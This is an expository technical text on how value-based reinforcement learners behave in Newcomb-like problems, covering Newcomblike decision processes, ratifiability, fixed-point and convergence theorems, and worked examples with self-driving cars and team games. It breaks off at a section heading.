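Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, blame much of the resulting trouble on abrupt choice rules. Under a greedy or ε-greedy rule, a tiny change in the estimates can change which action the learner prefers. This changes how often the learner meets each hidden state, which can lead to quite different estimates. One remedy is to make the policy a continuous function of the Q-values, as softmax does. Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that with any continuous rule, Q-learning and Sarsa both have a fixed point in partially observable problems. A fixed point is a set of Q-values that produces a policy under which the same Q-values are correct on average. Perkins and Precup point out that the proof did not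 establish that the learner ever reaches a fixed point.

An example with two actions shows why continuity matters. Suppose that when the learner chooses the first action with probability *x*, that action's value exceeds the second's by 2 − 3*x*. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 has only two policies. At *x* = 0.9 the second action is better by 0.7, and at *x* = 0.1 the first is better by 1.7, so the learner cannot settle on either policy. A softmax learner at temperature 1 instead chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^−(2 − 3x)). This probability is above *x* when *x* = 0 and below *x* when *x* = 1. Because it varies continuously with *x*, it must equal *x* somewhere in between, in this case at about 0.57.

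Whether the learner reaches that point depends on how strongly its policy responds to differences in value. Suppose it learns the values of its current policy exactly, adopts the softmax policy for those values, and repeats. At temperature 1, it converges to 0.57 from any starting point. At temperature 0.1, a fixed point exists near 0.65, but a learner that starts at 0.65 moves to 0.62, 0.79 and 0.02, then alternates between choosing the first action almost always and almost never.

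Perkins and Precup proved a general result of this kind for a learner that alternates between evaluating its policy with SARSA and revising it. The learner estimates each value as a weighted sum of features because it can't keep a separate entry for every state. If every action keeps some minimum probability, and the policy responds weakly enough to changes in the estimates, the learner converges to the same policy wherever it starts. This happens because revising any two policies shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed proportion.

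Their theorem does not specify how weak the response has to be, since that depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the learner doesn't know. It also doesn't guarantee that the limit is a good policy. In the two-action example, the learner at temperature 1 settles on taking the first action with probability 0.57. The first action is still better there by about 0.29, yet the learner takes the second 43% of the time. At lower temperatures, the fixed point is closer to 2/3, where the two actions are equally good, but the learner may not be able to reach it.

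Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, avoid the circularity by fixing the learner's exploratory behaviour in advance. The mix of hidden states behind each observation then stays the same, so the estimates have a fixed target. They aim to find the best *reactive* policy, which chooses using only the current observation.

Ordinary Q-learning can fail at this even in a corridor whose cells all look the same. The best policy is to keep walking right, for a total reward of 0, because leaving by the near exit on the left gives a reward of -1. But the cells differ in value, so no single table entry is correct for all of them. When Eberhard and colleagues ran the task with 1,000 random seeds, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

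Their remedy, Committed Q-learning, makes the learner stick with its choice until the observation changes. The estimate then converges to the value of the cell where the learner enters the corridor, which is the value it needs when deciding whether to enter. In the experiments, this version quickly found the best policy while acting ε-greedily on its current Q-values. The theorem does not cover that setting because it assumes fixed behaviour.

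The Q-values converge with probability 1 if every episode eventually ends, the learner gives every choice a positive probability, and the learning rates shrink in proportion to 1/*t*. If the environment is also "rewire-robust", the greedy policy with respect to these Q-values is the best reactive policy. Rewiring an environment changes only how the learner enters a group of states that look alike, and the new way in must be a mixture of the existing ones. The environment is rewire-robust if every policy that is optimal after such a change was already optimal before it. Earlier guarantees required the strictly stronger condition that all states that look alike have the same optimal action values.

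Some condition is necessary, because no table can be right in every environment. Eberhard and colleagues give an example in which two different states lead to the same observation. The learner must value that observation below 0 to choose correctly in one state and above 0 to choose correctly in the other.

### Why early Newcomb learners took one box

The simplest learning version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who forecasts the act itself and is right with probability *p*, whichever act it is. Let the opaque box hold 10 or nothing and the transparent one 5, the amounts Bell and colleagues use. A learner that takes one box finds the 10 whenever the forecast was right, so one-boxing earns 10*p* on average. A learner that takes both always gets the 5 and also finds the 10 whenever the forecast was wrong, so two-boxing earns 5 + 10(1 − *p*), or 15 − 10*p*. One-boxing is better if

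10*p* > 15 − 10*p*, that is, if *p* > 0.75.

With *p* = 0.9 the averages are 9 and 6, and with *p* = 0.6 they are 6 and 9. In general, the threshold for *p* is one half plus half the ratio of the visible sum to the hidden sum, so it is much higher here than with Nozick's amounts.

Neither average depends on the learner's policy, so the classical guarantee applies. A Q-learner whose exploration fades slowly enough therefore ends up taking one box whenever *p* is above 0.75. It needs no assumptions about causes, because it only compares the average reward that has followed each act.

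The result depends on what the learner can see. The forecast is a hidden state, and the Q-value for each act averages over it. If the opaque box were made of glass, the learner could have separate Q-values for a full box and an empty one. Taking both boxes would yield 15 rather than 10 when the box is full, and 5 rather than 0 when it is empty. A learner that counts only immediate rewards would therefore learn to take both, as causal decision theory recommends. With an accurate predictor, it would usually find the box empty and would earn less than the learner that could not see inside.

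Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran an experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their scenario, an underwater robot must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well when a second well is leaking too. Repairing costs 2,000 if the predictor forecast a repair and 4,000 if not. Leaving the leak alone costs 1,000 if the predictor forecast a repair and 3,000 if not. Treating these costs as negative payoffs, adding 4,000 to each and dividing by 200 gives 10, 0, 15 and 5. Repairing therefore corresponds to taking one box, and the threshold is again 0.75.

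A SARSA learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1 faced this choice 10,000 times, and Meyer and colleagues averaged its behaviour over 50 runs. It learned to repair when the predictions were very accurate and not to repair when their accuracy was close to zero, and it acted at random when their accuracy was around 0.75.

Meyer and colleagues describe the learner as unable to learn what to do at accuracies around 0.75, where the choice makes little difference to the expected payoff. At an accuracy of 0.76, repairing is better by only 0.2 in the rescaled payoffs. With a learning rate fixed at 0.1, random variation in the immediate rewards alone makes each estimate fluctuate by about 1, which is enough to hide that difference. A second learner, which averaged all its past payoffs, came closer to the policy that maximizes expected payoff.

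The same researchers also tested a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, in which the other party repairs with a fixed probability whatever the learner does. Leaving the leak alone then always saves the learner 1,000, and the learner stopped repairing. When the reward was the sum of both parties' payoffs, the learner learned to repair. The two experiments show that the learner's cooperation in Newcomb's problem came from the correlation between its acts and the forecasts, rather than from a general tendency to cooperate.

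Oesterheld (2018) states the general principle in *Doing what has worked well in the past*. He shows that an agent ends up following evidential decision theory in Newcomb-like problems if it repeats whatever high rewards have followed in similar situations, a rule psychologists call the "law of effect". He calls the result trivial to prove. The average reward that has followed an act in the past estimates the expected reward given that act, which evidential decision theory maximises. Even so, people are often surprised to hear the theory described as "doing what has worked well".

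Evolution can favour one-boxing even if no individual learns anything. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match predictors with players of two types. One type considers its own predictability and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. The predictors can see a player's type, so if they always act on it, one-boxers get $1 million and two-boxers get $1,000. In a version published in 2003, they report that evolution favours the one-boxing type and that a causal analysis supports this result without unusual assumptions about causation. A committed two-boxer could accept all of this because the predictors reward players for their type rather than their choice.

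In all of these results, according to Bell and colleagues, the agent assigns values to the things it chooses between, which may be policies or whole ways of deciding. If the predictor reads the policy, a learner that compares the average earnings of whole policies can still discover that one-boxing earns more. A learner that chooses a policy but assigns values to single actions does not make this comparison.

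In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) examines agents whose reward comes from an overseer. The overseer tries to estimate how much good the agent's choice has done, and the agent tries to get the highest score. The two may follow different decision theories, and whose theory determines the choice depends on what the overseer observes.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent has won, the score reflects the money. A causal agent then takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whichever decision theory the overseer holds. If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, it estimates the winnings. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate. An evidential overseer gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing a score of 101,000, while a causal overseer always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing. Because the agent's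 act causes its score, causal and evidential agents choose the same act, and the overseer's theory determines which one.

For its judgement to prevail, the overseer should therefore give the score before it learns the outcome. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. His analysis assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows a known decision theory, and does not cover how the agent learns. He leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes the behaviour of existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

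## The 2021 model: environments that respond to the policy

Bell and colleagues extended the MDP in 2021 to represent a predictor who reads the learner's policy. In their model, rewards and transitions can depend directly on the policy. The model covers Newcomb's problem, but they begin with a practical case, the self-driving car.

### Careful cars and the drivers around them

Suppose a company is testing whether its cars should drive carefully or more aggressively. Each morning, each car picks a style at random, and other drivers don't know which. If the careful days bring far fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, careful driving looks better. The company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers read about these cars or get used to them, and start cutting in front of them and denying them right of way. Trips now take much longer than they did on the careful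 days of the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The company measured the value of careful driving among drivers who did not expect it, and then changed what drivers expect by selling cars that always drive that way.

Human drivers seem to treat self-driving cars differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 when a driver cut in front of a nearby human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers. A similar difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds, although gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars. Drivers may be exploiting the cars on purpose, or they may have learned that the cars brake reliably. Either explanation would fit the 2021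 model. But the study compares Waymo cars with human drivers, so it doesn't measure how traffic would respond if Waymo changed its policy. Waymo has changed its policy. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic.

Recommendation systems are another example. A viewer who knows roughly how they work may skip a cat video she would enjoy, to avoid being recommended more cat videos for weeks. Bell and colleagues think most real environments respond only partly to an agent's policy, since most of what surrounds a self-driving car, for example, responds only to its actions.

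### Newcomblike decision processes

A Newcomblike decision process (NDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a discount factor γ, as an MDP does. Its two functions take the policy π as an additional input:

T(s, a, π) = the probabilities of the next state s′

R(s, a, s′, π) = the reward, which may be random but stays within fixed bounds

Here π is the whole policy, including what it would do in states other than *s*. If neither function depends on π, the NDP is an ordinary MDP.

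Both functions must be defined even for actions that the policy never takes. A model of careful cars, for example, has to specify what would happen if an always-careful car drove aggressively once, among drivers who expect it to be careful. To describe such a case, Jeffrey had to suppose that a person might decide on one act and perform another. In an NDP, the policy corresponds to the decision and the action drawn from it to the act, so the distinction is part of the model. The modeller still has to make the causal judgement that Skyrms found hidden in ratifiability, but does so explicitly, by choosing what depends on *a* and what depends on π.

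Fixing the environment's response to one policy π turns the NDP into an ordinary MDP, called the induced MDP of π. The learner may deviate from π in this MDP, but the environment still responds to π. The action values q_π(a | s) are those of π in the induced MDP.

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward when the environment responds to that same policy. Unlike in an MDP, it can depend on where the learner starts. Suppose each episode starts in one of two rooms and ends after one action. In room B, the learner can take a reward of 5 or leave it. In room A, it receives 10 with a probability equal to the chance that its policy would leave the 5 in room B. The optimal policy is to leave the 5 if the learner always starts in room A, even though it never enters room B, and to take the 5 if it always starts in room B.

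A bandit NDP has only one state. With γ = 0, the policy's expected reward is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

J(π) = Σ π(a) · q_π(a)

An NDP is continuous if T and R are continuous in the policy, so that small enough changes in the policy's probabilities have only small effects on the environment. Bell and colleagues expect this to hold in many real cases. Even someone who has a program's source code may be unable to work out its exact action probabilities, but can always estimate them by running it. Suppose a predictor runs the learner three times and predicts whichever action it takes most often. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor predicts one box with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With 1,001 runs, this probability rises very steeply near *p* = 1/2 but is still continuous.

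A continuous NDP always has an optimal policy, because the expected reward is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of policies, but a discontinuous NDP may have none. Suppose the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor knows *p* exactly and fills the opaque box only if *p* is above 1/2. Above that threshold, the learner's expected reward is 15 − 5*p*, which approaches 12.5 as *p* falls towards 1/2. It never reaches 12.5, because at exactly 1/2 the opaque box is empty and the expected reward is 2.5.

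### How an NDP differs from a game

One could also treat the car company and the other drivers as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies to it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach to compute how a car could punish a bullying driver with the least loss to itself, assuming the driver makes his best reply. In an experiment with a virtual car and human participants, the punishing policy discouraged bullying.

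The follower in a game maximises his own expected utility, whereas the environment in an NDP may respond to the policy in any way. Bell and colleagues think the NDP suits traffic better, because most people probably reason badly about rare disasters such as crashes and rely on a simplified picture of how a self-driving car behaves. However, the modeller must specify how drivers respond to every policy and cannot derive those responses from what the drivers want. A game can also be used to advise several players at once, while an NDP models the decisions of a single agent.

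Best replies also tend to change abruptly. A follower who slightly prefers one reply may switch entirely to another when the leader's policy changes a little, so a Stackelberg game can easily produce a discontinuous NDP.

### Strong and weak ratifiability

Write supp(π(· | s)) for the support of the policy in state *s*, meaning the set of actions it takes there with positive probability. Bell and colleagues define ratifiability relative to a set of states M. A policy π is *strongly ratifiable* on M if, for every state *s* in M,

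supp(π(· | s)) ⊆ argmax_a q_π(a | s)

In words, every action the policy takes has the highest action value given that policy. This is close to what philosophers mean by ratifiability.

A policy is *weakly ratifiable* on M if, in every state in M, q_π(a | s) is the same for all actions in the support. The definition puts no requirement on actions the policy never takes. Every deterministic policy is therefore weakly ratifiable, including always taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The weaker notion matters for learners that stop exploring and so may never discover that an untried action is better.

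An optimal policy can fail even the weak test. In an example from the 2021 paper, a learner takes action 1 with probability *p*, and the two actions have these values:

q(1) = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

q(2) = −100(p − 1/2)²

Action 1 always earns exactly 1 more than action 2, so no policy that mixes the two is weakly ratifiable. But the environment heavily penalizes any policy far from an even mixture. If *p* is the probability of taking action 1, the expected reward is *p* − 100(*p* − 1/2)², which is highest at *p* = 0.505, where it is about 0.50. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take action 1 every time, and it earns −24. Always taking action 2 is weakly ratifiable and earns −25, the lowest expected reward of any policy.

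### Four examples

In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability of taking one box, and let the predictor fill the opaque box with that same probability. One box is then worth 10*p* on average, and both boxes are worth 5 + 10*p*. The policy's expected reward is

J(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The optimal policy is *p* = 1, which earns 10. But taking both boxes has the higher action value at every *p*, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is *p* = 0. It earns 5, less than any other policy. Bell and colleagues compare taking both boxes to a driving manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut in without risk. Given how other drivers behave, the manoeuvre is always the better choice, but a car known for it meets worse traffic.

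In Death in Damascus, a man goes to Aleppo with probability *p* and to Damascus otherwise, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man. The man gets 10 if he escapes and 0 if he doesn't, so his expected reward is 10(1 − *p*) if he goes to Aleppo and 10*p* if he goes to Damascus. These are equal only at *p* = 1/2. At any other *p*, the city he visits more often is the worse one, so the even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy. His overall expected reward, 20*p*(1 − *p*), is also highest at *p* = 1/2. The only optimal policy in this problem therefore randomises, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

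In an asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. Aleppo is now worth 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, and Damascus is still worth 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3. The expected reward is 20*p* − 15*p*², which also peaks at *p* = 2/3.

The Coordination Game has two actions, *a* and *b*. The learner plays against an opponent who draws his action independently from the learner's own policy. Each gets 2 if both play *a*, 1 if both play *b* and 0 if they differ. If *p* is the probability of *a*, then *a* is worth 2*p* and *b* is worth 1 − *p*. Always playing *a* is strongly ratifiable, since *a* is then worth 2 and *b* nothing. Always playing *b* is strongly ratifiable for the same kind of reason. So is the mixture with *p* = 1/3, where both actions are worth 2/3. The expected reward is

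J(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1

This function has its minimum at *p* = 1/3, so the ratifiable mixture earns the least of all policies.

| Problem | Meaning of p | Expected reward | Optimal policy | Strongly ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | chance of taking one box | 5 + 5p | p = 1 (earns 10) | p = 0 (earns 5) |
| Death in Damascus | chance of Aleppo | 20p(1 − p) | p = 1/2 (earns 5) | p = 1/2 (earns 5) |
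| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | chance of Aleppo | 20p − 15p² | p = 2/3 (earns 6.67) | p = 2/3 (earns 6.67) |
| Coordination Game | chance of *a* | 3p² − 2p + 1 | p = 1 (earns 2) | p = 1 (earns 2), p = 0 (earns 1), p = 1/3 (earns 0.67) |

### Why every continuous NDP has a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous NDP has at least one policy that is strongly ratifiable in all states. Like Halpern's proof for single choices, theirs uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It relies on the fact that a policy in an ordinary MDP is optimal from every state exactly when each action it takes has the highest action value under that policy. A policy is therefore strongly ratifiable in every state if and only if it is optimal in the MDP it induces.

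For each policy π, let φ(π) be the set of policies that are optimal from every state in the induced MDP of π. We need to prove that some policy π belongs to φ(π).

1. The set of all policies is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that averaging the probabilities of any two policies gives another policy.
2. Each set φ(π) is non-empty, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy. It is also convex. In each state, the optimal policies are those that use only the best actions, and averaging two such policies never brings in another action.
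3. The sets fit together without gaps. Suppose the policies π_1, π_2, … approach π, the policies λ_1, λ_2, … approach λ, and each λ_i belongs to φ(π_i). Then λ must belong to φ(π). Once *i* is large enough, λ_i takes every action that λ takes. All of these actions are best in the induced MDP of π_i, so λ is optimal there too and does at least as well as any rival policy. As π_i approaches π, the rewards of λ and of the rival change continuously, so λ still does at least as well in the induced MDP of π.
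4. Under these conditions, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some policy π belongs to φ(π). That policy is optimal in its own induced MDP, and so it is strongly ratifiable.

In Death in Damascus, φ contains only "always go to Damascus" when *p* is above 1/2 and only "always go to Aleppo" when *p* is below 1/2. When *p* is exactly 1/2, it contains every policy, including the even mixture.

Continuity is a weaker requirement than Halpern's condition that randomizing must not itself be evidence about the state. A predictor who predicts the majority result of three runs violates Halpern's condition, but the theorem for NDPs still covers him. Neither proof shows how much a ratifiable policy earns.

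Step 3 relies on continuity, and a small change to Death in Damascus makes it fail. Suppose Death knows *p* exactly and goes to the city the man is more likely to visit, choosing Damascus if the chances are equal. If *p* is at most 1/2, Death goes to Damascus. Aleppo is then worth 10 and Damascus 0, so a ratifiable policy would always choose Aleppo, which contradicts *p* ≤ 1/2. If *p* is above 1/2, Death goes to Aleppo, and a ratifiable policy would always choose Damascus, which contradicts *p* > 1/2. So this NDP has no strongly ratifiable policy.

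The problem still has an optimal policy, which is to mix evenly. The man then survives with probability 1/2, and any other policy gives him a lower probability. The even mixture fails to be ratifiable only because Death breaks ties in favour of Damascus. If Death tossed a fair coin instead, each city would be worth 5 at *p* = 1/2 and the mixture would be ratifiable.

Death acts here as a rational follower in a zero-sum game, an opponent who sees the policy and makes his best reply. Bell and colleagues note that against such an opponent, a policy can be ratifiable only if it is a maximin strategy, one with the best worst case. A ratifiable policy is a best reply to the opponent's reply, which is a best reply to the policy, so the two form a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is maximin. Any ratifiable policy in such a game is therefore optimal, but one may not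 exist.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

In symbols, the Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP is

v*(s) = max_a E[ r + γ · v*(s′) ]

With one state and γ = 0, it requires the optimal policy's expected reward to equal the highest action value. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy earns 10, but given that policy, taking both boxes is worth 15. No policy can earn 15 on average, because the more often the learner takes both boxes, the more often the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

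A learner can use the equation to improve a policy one action at a time. In an MDP, switching to an action with a higher value given the current policy never lowers the expected reward, because nothing else changes. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that starts with *p* = 1 and switches to the higher-value action ends up with *p* = 0 and half the reward.

An NDP with several states also cannot always be divided into separate subproblems. In the two-room example, the best policy for a learner that starts in room A leaves 5 behind in room B. A learner that solved room B by itself would take the money and so earn nothing in room A.

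A strongly ratifiable policy satisfies the Bellman equation of the MDP it induces. For example, at *p* = 0 in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 5, which is what the policy earns. Q-learning's updates rely on that equation, which is a reason to expect trouble when a Q-learner faces a predictor.

### When the optimal policy is ratifiable

The optimal policy is strongly ratifiable in three of the four examples, and a little calculus shows why. With two actions, let *p* be the probability of action 1. The expected reward is J = *p* · q_1 + (1 − *p*) · q_2, and its rate of change as *p* rises is

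J′ = (q_1 − q_2) + (p · q_1′ + (1 − p) · q_2′)

The difference q_1 − q_2 is the direct effect of choosing action 1 more often while the environment's response stays fixed. The rest of the sum is the response effect, the gain or loss from the environment's reaction to the new policy. The optimal policy depends on both effects, but ratifiability depends only on the direct effect. In Newcomb's problem, the direct effect of choosing one box more often is −5 and the response effect is +10, so the reward rises with *p* even though taking both boxes has the higher action value.

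In the other three examples, the two effects are equal at every *p*. In Death in Damascus, both are 10 − 20*p*. They are equal because the reward depends on the learner's action and on a second action drawn independently from the same policy, and swapping these leaves the reward unchanged. Going to Aleppo while Death goes to Damascus gives the same reward as the reverse. Since the effects are equal, J′ is twice the direct effect. If the optimal policy mixes, J′ is zero, so actions 1 and 2 are equally good. If it always takes action 1, J′ cannot be negative there, so action 1 is at least as good as action 2. The optimal policy is strongly ratifiable in either case.

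A team whose members all share one policy has the same structure. Each member faces an NDP in which its teammates copy its policy, and the policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when no member can gain by deviating alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies games in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players use the same policy. It proves that if no small change to the shared policy would raise the team's expected payoff, no player can gain by deviating alone. The team's best shared policy is therefore always strongly ratifiable.

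The proof starts from the assumption that one player could gain, say, 1 on average by switching to some action. Each player in a team of two then switches to that action with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the old policy. Exactly one player switches with probability of about 2ε, and the team then gains 1 on average. Both switch with probability ε², and the team may then lose. If that loss is 10 and ε = 0.01, the expected gain is about 0.0198 and the expected loss is 0.001. The shared policy could therefore be improved, which contradicts the assumption that no small change would help. The argument works because the team gains the same amount whichever player switches alone. This condition fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor in effect draws one action from the learner's policy as his forecast. Starting from *p* = 1, the learner gains 5 if only its own action switches,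 but loses 10 if only the forecast does.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. Their best shared policy is for each to toss a coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. They could earn 2 by agreeing who goes where, but then they would no longer share a policy. Neither taxi can do better than 1.5 by changing alone. In another version, each group needs both taxis, so the taxis earn 1 if they go to the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but it is the worst shared policy, like the ratifiable mixture in the Coordination Game. The theorem guarantees that the best shared policy is ratifiable, but not that every ratifiable policy is good.

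Mixed optima seem to be common in teams. Emmons and colleagues generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched for the best shared policy. The best one they found was mixed in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the size of the game. Their theorem also holds approximately if the players' payoffs differ slightly, so no player can gain much by deviating.

For problems outside this class, some philosophers have proposed redefining an action's value. If a predictor forecasts by simulating the chooser, she may wonder whether she is the simulation. If she gives that even odds, then with Nozick's amounts one-boxing is better for her by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, even by causal reasoning. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) generalises this idea and shows that if the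 environment's response is a differentiable function of the policy, one way of assigning such beliefs makes every optimal policy pass the causal test. For some discontinuous responses, no reasonable way of assigning the beliefs always works.

Other policies also pass the revised test. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) examines a related problem, in which an agent forgets its earlier choices and so resembles a team of copies. A policy is acceptable under causal reasoning there exactly when it meets the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, and some suboptimal policies meet them. A value-based learner doesn't apply the revised test. Its Q-values come from the rewards that follow its real actions, so the differences between them reflect the direct effect but not the response effect.

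## The theorem: why a non-ratifiable policy cannot be the limit

A value-based learner's policy depends on its Q-values, so it changes as they change. Here π_t denotes the policy at time *t* and π_∞ denotes its limit, if the policy converges. Bell and colleagues prove that π_∞ must be strongly ratifiable if the learner meets two conditions. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that ordinary learning algorithms meet the conditions takes more work.

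### The conditions and the proof

The learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning that for every δ > 0, the probability that it takes an action whose Q-value is at least δ below the highest tends to 0.

Its Q-values must also be accurate in the limit. If π_t converges to π_∞, every Q-value must converge to q_π∞(a | s), the value of taking action a in state s when the environment responds to π_∞.

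Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper states that if such a learner's policy converges to π_∞, then π_∞ is strongly ratifiable on every state the learner visits infinitely often.

1. Suppose π_t converges to π_∞. Because the Q-values are accurate in the limit, they converge to the action values given π_∞.
2. Take any action a′ that is not best in state *s* given π_∞. Its action value is lower than the highest one by some amount δ.
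3. From some time on, every Q-value in *s* is within δ/4 of the corresponding action value. The Q-value of a′ is then at least δ/2 below the highest Q-value.
4. Because the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking a′ tends to 0, so π_∞(a′ | s) = 0.
5. This holds for every inferior action, so π_∞ takes only the best ones, which makes it strongly ratifiable.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner's policy converged to always taking one box. Under that policy, one box is worth 10 and both boxes are worth 15, so the gap δ is 5. Once each Q-value is within 1.25 of its true value, the Q-value for one box is at most 11.25 and the Q-value for both is at least 13.75. The learner then takes both boxes nearly every time, so its probability of taking one box cannot be approaching 1. The gap is 5 under every other policy too, so the same argument excludes every limit except always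 taking both.

The proof never compares the rewards of two policies. A learner that takes one box nearly every time earns nearly 10, and its Q-values correctly show that taking both boxes would yield 15 from the predictor it currently faces. The Q-values do not include how the predictor will respond once the learner starts taking both boxes more often. The learner therefore cannot stay with the best policy, even though its estimates are right.

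The proof puts no restriction on actions that are tied for best. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, both cities are worth 6.67 to a man who goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, so a softmax learner can settle on that mixture. The proof also doesn't apply to states that the learner stops visiting. If the learner passes through a room twenty times and never returns, its Q-values for that room stop changing, even if they are wrong.

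Bell and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers a learner that stores its estimates in a neural network instead of a table, provided that the estimates converge to the right action values. They prove this convergence only for tables and assume it for networks.

### Why the estimates become accurate

Q-values can be accurate in the limit even though much of the learner's data comes from a time when the environment was responding to different policies. Suppose that an action yielded 5 on average over its first 100 trials, and that it is worth 15 given the policy on which the learner eventually settles. If the Q-value is the average of all past rewards, it reaches 10 after 100 more trials and 14.9 after 9,900 more, because the old rewards' share of the average shrinks towards zero.

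Theorem 11, in the appendix to the 2021 paper, extends this reasoning to problems with many states. It covers learners that keep a table and face a continuous NDP. The update must have the form

Q_{t+1}(a | s) = (1 − α) · Q_t(a | s) + α · [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

where v(s′) is an estimate of the next state's value, and the expected difference between v(s′) and the highest Q-value in that state must tend to 0. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value itself, so it always qualifies. SARSA uses the Q-value of the action that the learner actually takes next. Expected SARSA, a variant of it, uses the average of the next state's Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Both qualify if the learner is greedy in the limit. If the next state has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 2, and the learner explores with probability 0.1, then the expected value of v(s′) is 9.2. At an exploration probability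 of 0.001, it is 9.992.

The learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, as in the classical theorem for Q-learning. With a constant rate of 0.1, which Meyer and colleagues used for their underwater robot, the sum of squares is infinite and the estimates fluctuate forever.

An entry's learning rates can sum to infinity only if the learner tries the entry's action infinitely often. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives two exploration schedules that achieve this and are also greedy in the limit. An ε-greedy learner can set ε to *c*/*n*, where *n* counts its visits to the state and *c* is between 0 and 1. A softmax learner can set its temperature to C/ln *n*, where C is the current gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state. With *m* actions, the softmax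 learner then takes each one with probability at least 1/(*mn*), whatever the scale of the rewards.

Singh and colleagues designed these schedules for ordinary MDPs, and in NDPs the softmax schedule can prevent a learner from converging to a ratifiable policy. With two actions, it always gives the action with the lower Q-value a probability of exactly 1/(*n* + 1), however close the two Q-values are. A learner that uses it therefore can't converge to an even mixture, which is the only ratifiable policy in Death in Damascus. A softmax learner can converge to that policy only if the temperature falls more slowly than the gap between the Q-values.

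The proof of Theorem 11 uses a lemma that Singh and colleagues proved to analyse SARSA. Let *e* be the largest error in the table. In the classical argument for Q-learning, the new estimate in the bracket is off by at most γ*e* on average, so the errors shrink towards zero. The lemma allows an extra error *c*_t at each step, as long as *c*_t tends to 0 and the random noise in the rewards stays within bounds. With γ = 0.9 and an extra error of 0.5 at every step, the largest error would fall only to 5, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. If the extra error later drops to 0.05, the largest error can fall to 0.5, and it can approach zero as the extra error does.

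In an NDP, the additional error has three sources. The rewards and the transition probabilities under the current policy π_t differ from those under π_∞, and the bracketed term in SARSA's update sometimes contains the value of an exploratory action. The last source disappears as exploration fades. The other two disappear because the NDP is continuous, so the environment's response to π_t approaches its response to π_∞ as π_t approaches π_∞.

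Without continuity, a learner can converge to a policy that is not ratifiable. Suppose that action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0 under every policy that takes each with positive probability, but that A gives 0 and B gives 1 if the policy is certain to take A. A learner whose exploration fades but never ends is never certain to take A. It always gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so it converges to always taking A. Its Q-values for A and B converge to 1 and 0, but the true values under the limit policy are 0 and 1, so B is the better action.

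These results all describe what happens after infinitely many steps. With ε = 1/*t*, an ε-greedy learner explores on average only about 14 times in its first million steps, so the Q-value of a rarely taken action may stay wrong for a very long time. Bell and colleagues found that convergence in their experiments was often slow for such simple problems, and they had no theoretical estimate of its speed.

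### A gap in the proof of accuracy

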